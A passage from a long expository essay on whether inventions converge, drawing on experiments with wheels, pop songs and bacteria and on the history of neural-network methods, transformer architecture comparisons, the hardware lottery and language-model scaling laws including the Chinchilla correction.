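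The students did not search at random. Most of their wheels were either balanced or heavier towards the top and front. Olivier Morin, a researcher outside the team, told Scientific American that the students had avoided changes that reduced both acceleration and speed. Shared intuitions about moving objects may have narrowed the search in every chain, much as shared habits led programmers to the same mistakes.

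In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory for the next one. Students who received a theory about keeping the weights close to the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. Those who received a theory about where the weight should be greatest built lopsided ones. What one student happened to write could thus influence the form of later wheels, but speeds rose at about the same rate as in the chains without theories. The theories may not fully explain the difference in form, though, because students also received their predecessor's wheels.

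### Which answer people adopt

The light-water reactor raised the question of whether a winning design wins on merit or because of an early lead. Salganik, Dodds and Watts studied this question with pop songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

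Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The experimenters randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier members of their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in each world, so the eight worlds amounted to eight runs from the same starting point.

The experimenters measured how much the worlds differed by comparing each song's share of the downloads in every pair of worlds. If a song had 10 per cent in one world and 4 per cent in another, the difference was six points. On average, the differences were larger than those between groups who chose without seeing download counts. They grew in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity, which made the early leaders more prominent. The most popular songs also got a larger share of the downloads when people could see what others had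 chosen.

Quality still affected how well a song did. The experimenters measured quality by a song's success among people who chose independently. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could finish almost anywhere. A later run with 2,930 participants from a different population had similar results.

This is good experimental support for the idea behind Arthur's model, that small early leads can change which of several acceptable options wins. The lock-in was not complete, because downloading one song didn't stop anyone from downloading another. A worse option is also less likely to win in engineering than in pop music, since a mine owner can measure how much coal an engine burns. And because the songs already existed, the experiment can't show whether separate bands would have written the same ones.

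The experimenters also pointed out that the more people know about each other's choices, the more they seem to agree, and the more predictable a hit looks afterwards. Someone who could see only one of the eight worlds, just as historians of technology can see only one history, would find a clear favourite and might easily conclude that it had to win.

### Evolution as a comparison

Both sides also appeal to biology, most directly in their dispute over eyes. Vertebrate and octopus eyes work on the same principle but differ in form. In vertebrates, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they pass through the retina, while in octopuses the fibres run behind. The eyes also did not evolve fully independently, because both groups inherited light-sensitive proteins and some of the genes that control eye development from a common ancestor.

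Bacteria allow a fairer count, because an experimenter can record every population instead of choosing striking examples. In 1988 the American biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from one strain and gave them all the same sugar solution. Every population evolved to grow faster in it than the original strain. Robert Woods and colleagues examined four genes after 20,000 generations and reported in 2006 that two of them had changed in every population. Although the populations largely matched in which genes changed, very few had exactly the same mutation.

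After more than 30,000 generations, one population also began to feed on the citrate in the solution, which *E. coli* normally can't do when oxygen is present. None of the other populations did. In a 2008 paper, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski investigated the cause by restarting the population's evolution from samples the laboratory had frozen at regular intervals. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations. Samples from later generations were significantly more likely to evolve the ability again. They concluded that at least one earlier mutation, in place by about generation 20,000, had made the ability easier to evolve.

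This result favours contingency, but it depends on the conditions. In 2016 a group led by Scott Minnich reported that when it selected bacteria directly for using citrate, 46 separate mutants appeared, some in as few as 12 generations. In Lenski's flasks, the sugar led to selection for other abilities. This roughly parallels Merton's condition for multiples, since an ability that evolves repeatedly under strong selection may hardly ever appear without it.

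The comparison with technology is limited. Mutations arise without regard to what a bacterium needs, whereas engineers can aim at a goal and borrow parts from unrelated machines. Engineers can also copy each other, which bacteria in separate flasks can't. Lenski's populations all started from the same strain, which favours convergence just as Bell's and Gray's shared equipment did.

### What counted as the same

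The red-card analysts, who were looking for a fact, agreed 56 per cent of the time, while pairs of submissions from the contest's secret group, who were designing something, matched only about 10 per cent of the time. This difference seems to confirm the objection from design, but comparing the two results directly may be misleading.

But the analysts' verdicts had only two possible values, so teams that tossed coins would have agreed half the time. The contestants had 1,024 possible combinations, so random choices would have matched about once in 1,000 pairs. Relative to chance, the contestants' designs agreed far more than the analysts' findings did. This comparison is still unfair, because many of the 1,024 combinations may not make sense and some matching pairs came from the same person.

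The other experiments differ just as much in what they counted.

| Experiment | Broad description | Narrow description |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-missile programs | Every program gave the correct output on at least 99% of tests | Programs failed together about ten times as often as unrelated failures would |
| Red cards | 56% of pairs reached the same verdict | At most 9% of pairs adjusted for the same variables |
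| Gene-segment contest, secret group | All submissions drew on the same ten techniques | About 10% of pairs of submissions used the same combination |
| Songs | The best songs rarely did badly in any world | A song's share of downloads varied from world to world |
| Bacteria | All 12 populations grew faster | Very few shared an exact mutation |

In each row, agreement is high under the broad description and much lower under the narrow one, except for the shared failures in the first row. This is true whether people were finding something or making something. The experiments also differed in who took part, how much time and pay they got, and how much contact they had with each other. None of them directly compares discovery with design under equal conditions.

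### A direct test

A fair comparison would keep the people, the equipment and the number of possible answers the same, and change only the task. The French wheel would suit this well. Half the teams would roll a wheel whose weights were hidden under a cover and work out where the weights were. The other half would arrange the weights on an uncovered wheel so that it reached the bottom within a set time. Both tasks have 20,736 possible answers. Some arrangements roll in exactly the same way as others, so the experimenters would have to choose hidden arrangements that roll differently from all the rest.

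The experimenters should also vary how tightly each task restricts the answer. Some teams looking for hidden weights would get plenty of accurately timed rolls, and others only a few rough ones. Some teams building wheels would have a target that only a handful of arrangements could meet, and others a target that hundreds could meet. With 40 teams in each of these four conditions, each condition would give 780 pairs to compare, but many pairs would share a team, so they would not count as 780 independent observations.

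Before anyone rolled a wheel, the experimenters would decide what counts as a match. They could use three definitions: identical positions, positions within one notch of each other, and the same general type, such as compact or top-heavy. They would then count every pair of teams, including pairs in which a team failed.

Teams with good evidence about the hidden weights would almost certainly agree more than teams with an easy building target, so that finding would be of little interest. The useful result would be how often the builders agreed compared with chance. If 400 arrangements met the easy target and teams chose among them at random, one pair of teams in 400 would match. A match rate of one in five would mean that something was drawing people to the same few arrangements. Repeating the experiment in several countries, with people of different training, would help to show whether the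 cause was the wheel or a shared education.

The same experiment could test claims about timing. If freedom of design makes a function arrive sooner, teams with the easy target should succeed earlier than teams with the hard one, and the second team to succeed should follow the first more quickly. The red-card result also suggests that teams with only a few rough rolls should disagree about where the weights are, perhaps more than builders with a hard target disagree about where to put them.

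Even a clear result would not show how many good designs exist for a reactor or a turbine, because nobody can afford to build hundreds of versions of either. For software, The Shape of Code reports that people have started to experiment with many versions of one program now that language models can write them cheaply. Versions from the same model would probably share more mistakes than the work of students at two universities, so they would be poor substitutes for the work of independent inventors. But researchers can still measure how well the versions perform, as they do when automated searches test large numbers of neural networks.

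## How often AI architectures were reinvented, and how much the choice matters

Researchers can build thousands of neural networks and score them all on one test, so neural networks provide more evidence than reactors or turbines about how much freedom designers have. A neural network takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, and multiplies and adds them in many layers to produce another list, such as the chances that the photograph shows a cat or a dog. The multipliers are the network's *weights*. The *architecture* is the arrangement of these operations, including how many layers there are and which numbers feed into which. The *training method* is the procedure that sets the weights. It includes the examples, the measure of error and the rule for reducing that error.

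An architecture can do badly simply because its training didn't suit it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, when they used an older training rule with batches of more than 128 examples. Several of the best-known multiples in AI are training methods rather than architectures, so they provide little evidence about whether separate groups would build the same network.

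### Backpropagation

To train a network, a researcher needs to know how a small change in each weight would change the error. Suppose a network has two weights, 2 and 3, and multiplies its input by each in turn. An input of 1 becomes 2 and then 6. If the right answer is 5 and the error is the square of the difference, the error is 1. The researcher then works backwards to find each weight's slope, which is how fast the error rises as that weight rises. The error rises 2 × (6 − 5) = 2 times as fast as the output. The output rises twice as fast as the second weight, so that weight's slope is 2 × 2 = 4. The output rises three times as fast as the first weight, so that weight's slope is 2 × 3 = 6. To reduce the error, both weights should come down, the first by more.

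*Backpropagation* finds the slope for every weight in a network in one backward pass, starting at the last layer and reusing each result for the layer before. Finding the slopes by changing one weight at a time would take a million runs for a million weights.

| Who | When | What they had |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Dreyfus | 1962 | A derivation from the chain rule of calculus |
| Seppo Linnainmaa | 1970 | The efficient modern form, with computer code |
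| Paul Werbos | 1974 and 1981 | A preliminary discussion of neural networks, then an efficient application to them |
| David Parker; Yann LeCun | 1985 | Related work on neural networks |
| David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams | 1986 | The paper that made the method popular |

These dates come from *Who invented backpropagation?* and from *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, in which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber complains that LeCun, Hinton and a co-author credited the wrong people. Schmidhuber has priority claims of his own, so he is not neutral, but Hinton concedes the main point. According to Synced (2020), Hinton said that people in other fields had invented the method long before Rumelhart independently did, and that the 1986 authors did not know the history.

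The earlier work was easy to miss. Liu notes in *backstory of backpropagation* that Linnainmaa's version was an unpublished master's thesis in Finnish, and that Werbos could not publish his until about 1982. Liu also argues that backpropagation was a small step from a method widely known among control theorists in the 1950s.

Mathematics determined much of backpropagation. The slope of the error has one correct value for each weight, so any two correct methods must agree on it, and storing intermediate results is an obvious way to save work. But people still had to decide to train neural networks this way. Linnainmaa, for instance, was studying how rounding errors build up in a calculation. People also had to choose smooth units first, because many early networks used units that switched abruptly between on and off. Such a unit has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which leaves nothing to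 pass backwards.

Parker, LeCun, and Rumelhart's group each arrived at backpropagation within about two years of one another, once people were looking for a way to train networks with several layers, which fits Merton's condition well. The 16 years between Linnainmaa's thesis and the 1986 paper resemble the wait for cheap aluminium, because, as Schmidhuber points out, computers had become 10,000 times cheaper for the same speed since the 1960s.

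### Two generative methods

A variational autoencoder trains networks to produce new examples, such as pictures of faces. One network compresses each picture into a short code, and another rebuilds the picture from the code. The code includes some randomness, so that a new random code will also produce a plausible face. This randomness makes training difficult, because backpropagation can't find the slope of a random draw.

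Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam posted a solution in December 2013, and Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra at DeepMind posted essentially the same one in January 2014. Both groups drew the random number separately and calculated the code as mean + spread × random number. With a mean of 5, a spread of 2 and a draw of 0.5, the code is 6. Raising the mean by 1 raises the code by 1, and raising the spread by 1 raises it by 0.5, so the code now has a slope with respect to each. Kingma and Welling later wrote that the two groups had worked independently.

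Both groups took their measure of error from existing statistics, and calculus then determined the slopes. They still designed their networks differently, with the DeepMind group putting random codes at several layers. In June 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in Montreal published a different way to generate pictures, generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes pictures and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Three groups therefore published ways to generate pictures within about six months, but only two of them used the same operating principle.

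Similarly, three groups published rectified flow, stochastic interpolants and flow matching, which are closely related methods, within about a month of each other in September and October 2022. In the simplest version, the trainer pairs a random number with a real data value and draws a straight line between them. If the random number is −1, the data value is 3 and crossing the line takes one unit of time, a point a quarter of the way along is at 0 and has a velocity of 4. From many such points, the network learns the average velocity at each place and time. To generate new data, it starts from a new random number and follows those velocities.

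A theorem guarantees that following the averages reproduces the right spread of values at every moment, so all three groups could rely on the same trick. The theorem doesn't require a straight line, and the groups used different paths. They had also all read the same recent work on diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, so their agreement is more like Bell and Gray's than like the agreement between the two Venus tables.

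### How attention works

The transformer architecture has a less straightforward history. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues designed it at Google for translation and described it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its central operation, *attention*, lets the network use information from other words when it processes each one. In the sentence "The dog buried the bone because it was full", the network needs information from "dog" to interpret "it".

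1. For every word, the network calculates three lists of numbers with learned weights. They are called the query, the key and the value.
2. It multiplies the query for "it" by the key for each word, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Suppose this gives scores of 4 for "dog", 2 for "bone" and 0 for "buried", and ignore the other words.
3. It divides each score by the square root of the number of entries in a key. With four entries, the scores become 2, 1 and 0.
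4. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each by the total. This step, the *softmax*, gives shares of 67, 24 and 9 per cent.
5. It adds up the words' values in those proportions. The result for "it" now consists mostly of information from "dog".

The original transformer ran attention eight times in parallel in each layer, with different weights each time. It used six layers to read the source sentence and six to write the translation. Between the attention steps, it passed each word's numbers through a small ordinary neural network.

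Most earlier translation networks were *recurrent*. They read one word at a time and kept a running summary, so they couldn't process the hundredth word until they had processed the first ninety-nine. A transformer compares all the words at once, so a chip that does many calculations in parallel can train it much faster. On a standard English–German test, the smaller transformer scored 27.3 on BLEU, a measure of agreement with human translations. ConvS2S, another network without recurrence, scored 25.2 and took about three times as much computation to train.

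### Whether anyone else reached the transformer

Attention existed before Vaswani and colleagues built a network that was in some sense "all attention", as Gundersen (2025) puts it in *A History of Large Language Models*. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had added attention to a recurrent translator in 2014, and Turing Post reports that Bengio came up with the name. A few weeks later, Alex Graves and colleagues at DeepMind published a network that looked things up in a memory in much the same way. Attention itself is therefore arguably a multiple, an invention made independently more than once.

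Before the transformer, researchers had also used self-attention, which relates the words of a text to each other, for reading comprehension and summaries. The transformer also has shortcuts that carry numbers past a layer unchanged. akmaier's *Five Months in Munich* dates two well-known networks with such shortcuts to May and December 2015, and traces the idea to a 1991 thesis by Sepp Hochreiter, then Schmidhuber's student. Within the transformer team, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention, and Noam Shazeer proposed the scaling in step 3 and the parallel copies.

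Schmidhuber has the strongest claim to an earlier version. In 1991 he described "fast weight" networks, in which one network continually rewrites another's weights. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) shows that these are formally equivalent, apart from one rescaling step, to the "linear" transformers that other researchers had recently designed. To see why, suppose two words have keys of 1 and 2 and values of 5 and 3, and the query is 4. Without the softmax, attention gives (4 × 1) × 5 + (4 × 2) × 3 = 44. A network can get the same answer by keeping a running total, 1 × 5 + 2 × 3 = 11, and then multiplying it by 4, without going back to the separate words.

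Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, in *Practical Computational Power of Linear Transformers and Their Recurrent and Self-Referential Extensions*, accordingly describe linear transformers as both recurrent networks and attention networks. The linear transformer was genuinely invented twice, almost thirty years apart, but it differs from the 2017 transformer. The softmax in the 2017 design prevents the regrouping, so the model has to keep every key and value, and its memory grows with the text.

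Vaswani and colleagues at Google believed theirs was the first network of its kind to rely entirely on self-attention. Its nearest rivals, ByteNet and ConvS2S, were also designed to avoid processing words one after another, but they used convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position. In September 2017 Tao Shen and colleagues in Sydney published a network for reading sentences that also used attention without recurrence or convolution, but by then they had seen Google's paper, and they compared their design with its attention mechanism.

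The transformer should therefore count as a singleton for now, although its function and most of its parts were multiples. It may be what Merton called a forestalled multiple, because everybody in the field could read about it within days. Given ConvS2S, machine translation would very likely have moved away from recurrence soon anyway, though not necessarily to attention.

### Comparisons of language architectures

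How much that would have mattered depends on how well the alternatives perform. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained more than 100 language models, ranging from about 15 million to 40 billion weights, with ten architectures. The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the ten on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

| Architecture | Smallest version | Largest version |
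|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 56.9 | 81.5 |
| Transformer with gated units | 57.0 | 82.9 |
| Transformer with a mixed output step | 57.9 | 81.4 |
| Evolved Transformer | 57.1 | 78.3 |
| Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it goes | 49.4 | 68.0 |
| Lightweight convolution | 51.3 | 64.1 |

At the smallest size, the first four are within a point of each other. At the largest, with 2 to 3 billion weights, the Evolved Transformer has fallen behind, and the gap between the standard transformer and convolution has grown from under 6 points to more than 17. Tay and colleagues concluded that the standard transformer improves most reliably with size, though it is not the best at every size. The designs that kept up were small modifications of it.

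The test may have favoured the transformer, which would weaken the result as evidence that designers have little freedom in choosing an architecture. Tay and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps and with much the same settings, which they took from an earlier project on transformers. A convolutional network that had been tuned for years might have done better.

Gundlach and colleagues tuned their networks separately when they compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before 2017. To match a transformer, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much at a higher level. They estimate that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the computing budgets of 2017 and, for an early kind of transformer, 352-fold at those of 2023.

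The last figure is a long extrapolation, since their largest transformer had 29 million weights and GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020. They warn that the result is sensitive to small errors in the trend. They also found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Other methods give widely different estimates. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared 103 published transformers with 127 other models and put the advantage at about sevenfold, although Gundlach and colleagues cite it for a figure of 60, presumably from another version.

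Their other main result is more secure. They took a modern transformer and undid four improvements that researchers had made since 2017, such as the way it records word order. Most single changes altered efficiency by less than a factor of two, and the old and new versions improved with scale at nearly the same rate. Vaswani and colleagues had also found that two ways of recording word order gave nearly identical results. So designers seem free to choose these details, while the choice between attention and recurrence matters more as models grow. This resembles Kelly's division between an expected type and accidental versions, and the evidence for it is better than the evidence he had for the light bulb.

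### Comparisons of image architectures

Vision is a harder case for that view. Convolutional networks dominated image recognition for most of the 2010s. In 2020 researchers began cutting pictures into patches and feeding them to a transformer as if they were words. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) states that these vision transformers outperform ResNets, a common type of convolutional network, by a significant margin on large datasets, and this became the usual verdict.

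Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, thought such comparisons tested transformers against weak convolutional networks. They trained a newer convolutional network on about four billion labelled images, and it scored 90.4 per cent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. They estimated that this took 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. One vision transformer reached 90.2 per cent with the equivalent of 120,000 core-hours, and another needed 280,000 to reach 90.45 per cent. The transformers' scores came from earlier work with a slightly different dataset, but the results are so close that neither architecture has a clear advantage.

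The convolutional network may owe part of this success to ideas borrowed from transformers. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes another convolutional network that matched vision transformers. Its designers changed an ordinary ResNet step by step, partly in imitation of a transformer, and they acknowledge that researchers had already tried many of the changes separately.

### A catalogue of 423,000 designs

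Comparisons of famous architectures leave out the designs that nobody chose. To include them, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) trained every design of a certain kind in *NAS-Bench-101*. They fixed the outline of a small image-recognition network and varied the block that it repeats. Each block could have up to five operations, chosen from three types, and up to nine connections. They trained each of the resulting designs, about 423,000 in all, three times with the same settings.

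More than half of the designs scored above 90 per cent on a simple image test. The best scored 94.32 per cent, and a block like the one in ResNet, which people had designed by hand, scored 93.12. Under the match formula, the chance that two people choose the same design depends heavily on what score is good enough. If 90 per cent is enough, over 200,000 designs are acceptable, and two people picking among them at random would almost never match. But only 11 other designs were statistically hard to distinguish from the best, and two people picking at random from those 12 would match one time in 12.

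A random pick from the researchers' list of possible blocks had only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being one of the 12. However, similar designs tended to have similar scores, and about 35 per cent of the list was within six small changes of a top design. Search by small changes therefore works better here than in Kauffman's most rugged landscapes. Every design on the list is a small convolutional network with the same outline, so the list only shows how much form can vary within one operating principle.

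### Newer designs

Since then, developers have mostly modified the transformer rather than replacing it. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer contains many small networks, and a router sends each word to only a few of them, so the model can store more without doing more computation per word. Hinton and others published the basic idea in 1991, and Shazeer and colleagues applied it to large language networks in 2017. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion at a time. During 2025, Meta, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and OpenAI all released models of this type. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain from this design at about a factor of two.

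Hybrids combine attention with layers that keep a running total, as linear transformers do. Some use *state-space* layers, a related design that also updates a fixed-size summary. Irie and Gershman explain the connections among these networks, transformers and the fast weights of 1991 in *Fast Weight Programming and Linear Transformers*. The Israeli company AI21 released a hybrid in March 2024 with one attention layer for every seven state-space layers. In autumn 2025, Alibaba and Moonshot AI each released a hybrid in which one layer in four uses full attention. MiniMax tried a hybrid in January 2025 but returned to full attention in a model it released that October, so the companies had not settled on one design.

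Diffusion language models start with a text of blanks and fill in many words at once, over several passes. LLaDA, a Chinese model from February 2025, performed about as well as an ordinary language model of similar size. Its developers changed the training and the order in which it writes words, but its network is still a transformer.

Software now also does some of the searching. The Evolved Transformer in Tay and colleagues' comparison came from an automated search in 2019. In July 2025 a group in China reported that ASI-Arch, a system of language-model agents, had proposed and tested 1,773 designs and rated 106 of them better than the best existing linear-attention networks. If that is right, many different designs can work well. But one system produced all 106 from the same starting design and the same collection of papers, so they are not separate inventions. The group also tested them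 at small sizes, where the Evolved Transformer had looked good too.

All this may overstate the role of architecture. Gundlach and colleagues cite a September 2026 piece by Patel and Han. According to its title, progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is coming mostly from data.

### Convergence and copying

Nearly every leading language model uses some version of the transformer because the laboratories adopted the same invention, much as others copied Watt's engine. Google published the paper that introduced it and released the software, and by 2023 all eight authors had left the company, several to found AI companies and one to join OpenAI. The transformer's wide use therefore does not show that the laboratories separately found the one efficient design.

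The design details support the same conclusion. Gundlach and colleagues built their modern transformer from what they call standard choices for three parts: the formula inside each small network, the way of recording word order, and the step that keeps numbers in a convenient range. Meta's LLaMA used the same three in February 2023, as did many later open models. These choices make only a modest difference, so laboratories working in isolation would probably have varied them more. When laboratories agree on details that matter this little, they have usually copied them or learned them from the same source.

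The newest hybrids also have a common source. The running-total layers in both Alibaba's and Moonshot's models use versions of an update rule that researchers in Switzerland proposed for linear transformers in 2021.

Secrecy sometimes allows a better test of reinvention. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that it had trained a model called o1 to reason at length before answering, but it didn't publish the method. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI each released a similar model with a description of its training. Both had used a fairly simple form of trial and error with rewards, without the elaborate search procedures that many outsiders expected. This is partial convergence on a training method, though the two companies, like Rateau and Curtis with their turbines, already knew that the goal was achievable.

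### The hardware lottery

Laboratories also use the same kinds of chips, which make some architectures much cheaper to run than others. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the 1980s, but ordinary processors handled the huge multiplications badly. Graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games and film, solved this problem. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips. She worries that unsuitable hardware may now be holding back other ideas in the same way. Capsule networks,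 an attempt to fix weaknesses in convolution, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips.

The obvious reply is that engineers adapted the chips to networks that already worked. Google's first AI chip, in use from 2015, ran the networks in its data centres, and recurrent networks were a sizeable part of that work. The chip came before the transformer, so it can't have been designed to favour transformers. Nvidia added special circuits for transformers only in 2022, after transformers had succeeded. Hooker accepts much of this. She writes that hardware is catching up with research, and that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different chips.

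Arthur's model of increasing returns would predict influence in both directions, and hardware did affect the transformer's form. Vaswani and colleagues considered two ways of scoring a query against a key. The one they chose was much faster because programmers had already optimised matrix multiplication, but it worked worse with long keys until they added the division in step 3. Smith and colleagues' vision results also depended on the chip. On the older TPU-v3, their convolutional network would have needed about 250,000 hours, if their printed figure is in thousands, as the context implies. Two of the vision transformers needed 210,000 and 230,000 hours, so the convolutional network would have lost its small lead.

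The hardware lottery does not fully explain why the LSTM lost to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues counted arithmetic operations rather than hours, which excludes the transformer's advantage of running in parallel, and the LSTM still fell further behind as the networks grew. Hardware could have contributed indirectly, by leading researchers to spend years tuning transformers and almost no time tuning large LSTMs.

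*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies Hooker's argument to diffusion language models, warning that researchers may neglect them because chips favour transformers. That example is weak, since most of these models are transformers and run on the same chips. The risk of neglect is greater for an architecture that needs a different kind of chip. Hooker estimated that developing a new chip costs 30 to 80 million dollars and takes two to three years. A company would have to commit that money before anyone could train the architecture at the sizes where its advantages might first appear, according to Gundlach and colleagues' evidence.

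## Regularities shared by AI systems, and what they imply for timing

An engineer can choose the shape of a bridge but not the strength of steel. Similarly, the companies that build language models could have chosen other architectures, but perhaps with any architecture they would have discovered the same facts about how networks improve as they grow, or what they learn. If so, companies that never copied each other could build systems of similar ability at around the same time, even if the systems worked differently inside. This would be a good reply to the objection from design.

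### How error falls as data grows

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at Baidu, the Chinese search company, looked for a regularity of this kind. They trained leading neural networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on samples of data that roughly doubled in size at each step, and looked for the best network size for each sample.

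In all four fields the error followed a *power law*:

error = α × m^β

Here *m* is the number of training examples, and α and β are constants that the researchers fit to their results. For translation, β was about −0.128, so doubling the data multiplied the error by 2^−0.128, or about 0.915, anywhere on the curve. At that rate, halving the error takes about 225 times as much data. Most theories had predicted a β of −0.5, which would require only four times as much data, or −1, which would require twice as much. The measured values ranged from −0.07 to −0.35, and nobody could derive them from theory.

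Hestness and colleagues also found that a better architecture lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. On the translation task, a design with 10 per cent less error would then have the same effect as about 2.3 times as much data, whatever the size of the dataset. They described progress in architecture as depending on "unreliable epiphany", and thought that larger datasets and more computation were a safer route. On this view, the task determines the slope, and a better design can only reduce the data needed to reach a given error by a constant factor.

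There was little evidence for that part of their result. They had six networks for four fields, so at most two fields had more than one network to compare. The slope also depended on what they held constant. When they kept a translation network at one size, the error levelled off, and the fitted slope β was −0.30 or −0.36.

### The formula and a worked example

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found similar power laws for language models. They measured *loss*, which depends on the probability a model gives to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). A loss of 2 means that this probability is typically e^−2, or about 13.5 per cent, and a lower loss means better predictions. Loss fell smoothly as they increased the number of weights or the amount of text or computation, and some of the trends held over a ten-million-fold range.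 The width and depth of the network made little difference within wide limits, so designers could choose them freely.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with a bigger budget should spend most of it on a larger model. A team at DeepMind disagreed. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers and fitted this formula:

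L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every next word.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of weights.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model has to train on less text. To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens.

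Their published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a graph and fitted the formula again. The three people who wrote the Mechanize essay all worked on this correction. The new fit changed E from 1.6934 to 1.8172, A from 406.4 to 482.01, α from 0.3392 to 0.3478, B from 410.7 to 2085.43, and β from 0.2849 to 0.3658.

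With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's 70 billion weights raised to the power 0.3478 come to about 5,915, and 482.01 divided by 5,915 is 0.081. The other entries in the table come from the same kind of calculation.

| | Chinchilla, original | Gopher, original | Chinchilla, corrected | Gopher, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.693 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited weights | 0.085 | 0.053 | 0.081 | 0.050 |
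| Loss from limited text | 0.142 | 0.221 | 0.075 | 0.132 |
| Predicted loss | 1.92 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 2.00 |

Both versions correctly predict that Chinchilla would beat the much larger Gopher, but they differ on the best design. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the original constants give an optimum of about 41 billion weights and 59 tokens per weight (Besiroglu and colleagues put the ratio at about 70). The corrected constants give about 73 billion weights and 18 tokens per weight, close to the 20 tokens per weight that DeepMind used, which came from two other methods. The DeepMind team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early.

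The mistake would have mattered little in practice. Under the corrected formula, the 41-billion-weight model's loss is only about 0.003 higher than the best possible, equivalent to wasting a tenth of the computation. Gopher's proportions were much worse, since a well-proportioned model could have reached the same predicted loss with about half the computation. Under the law, therefore, extreme designs do worse, but a fairly wide range of sizes work about equally well.

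### Why the two laws disagreed

With ten times the computation, the model should be 5.5 times larger and the training text 1.8 times longer under Kaplan's rule, while each should be about 3.2 times larger under Hoffmann's. Researchers usually express this as an exponent, with the best model size growing as computation to the power 0.73 in Kaplan's result and 0.50 in Hoffmann's.

Developers had already acted on the first rule. They trained GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher on about 300 billion tokens each, and Megatron-Turing NLG on 270 billion, although it had three times as many weights as GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this pattern to Kaplan's rule and GPT-3's example, so the five companies that built these models chose similar amounts of data because they shared a mistake. Someone who knew only the models' specifications might have inferred that 300 billion tokens was the efficient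 amount.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the cause was the *learning rate*, the size of each adjustment to the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training. Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for every run, so short runs ended before the rate had come down.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They first reproduced Kaplan's exponent of 0.88, the value before the final adjustment for batch size, and then changed the method step by step.

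| Step | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.86 |
| Count the computation in the network's last layer | 0.70 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate on a schedule that fits each run | 0.57 |
| Choose the batch size and learning rate for each model size, with no lowering at the end | 0.52 |

Leaving out the last layer, which gives a score to every token in the vocabulary, understates the computation by about 10 per cent in the larger models but about 90 per cent in the smallest. Kaplan's method also used a warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. It lasted for 1.57 billion tokens, longer than the best total training time for some small models. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training made only a small difference, although Hoffmann's team had suspected that it mattered. On a second dataset, the same steps lowered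 the exponent from 0.84 to 0.50.

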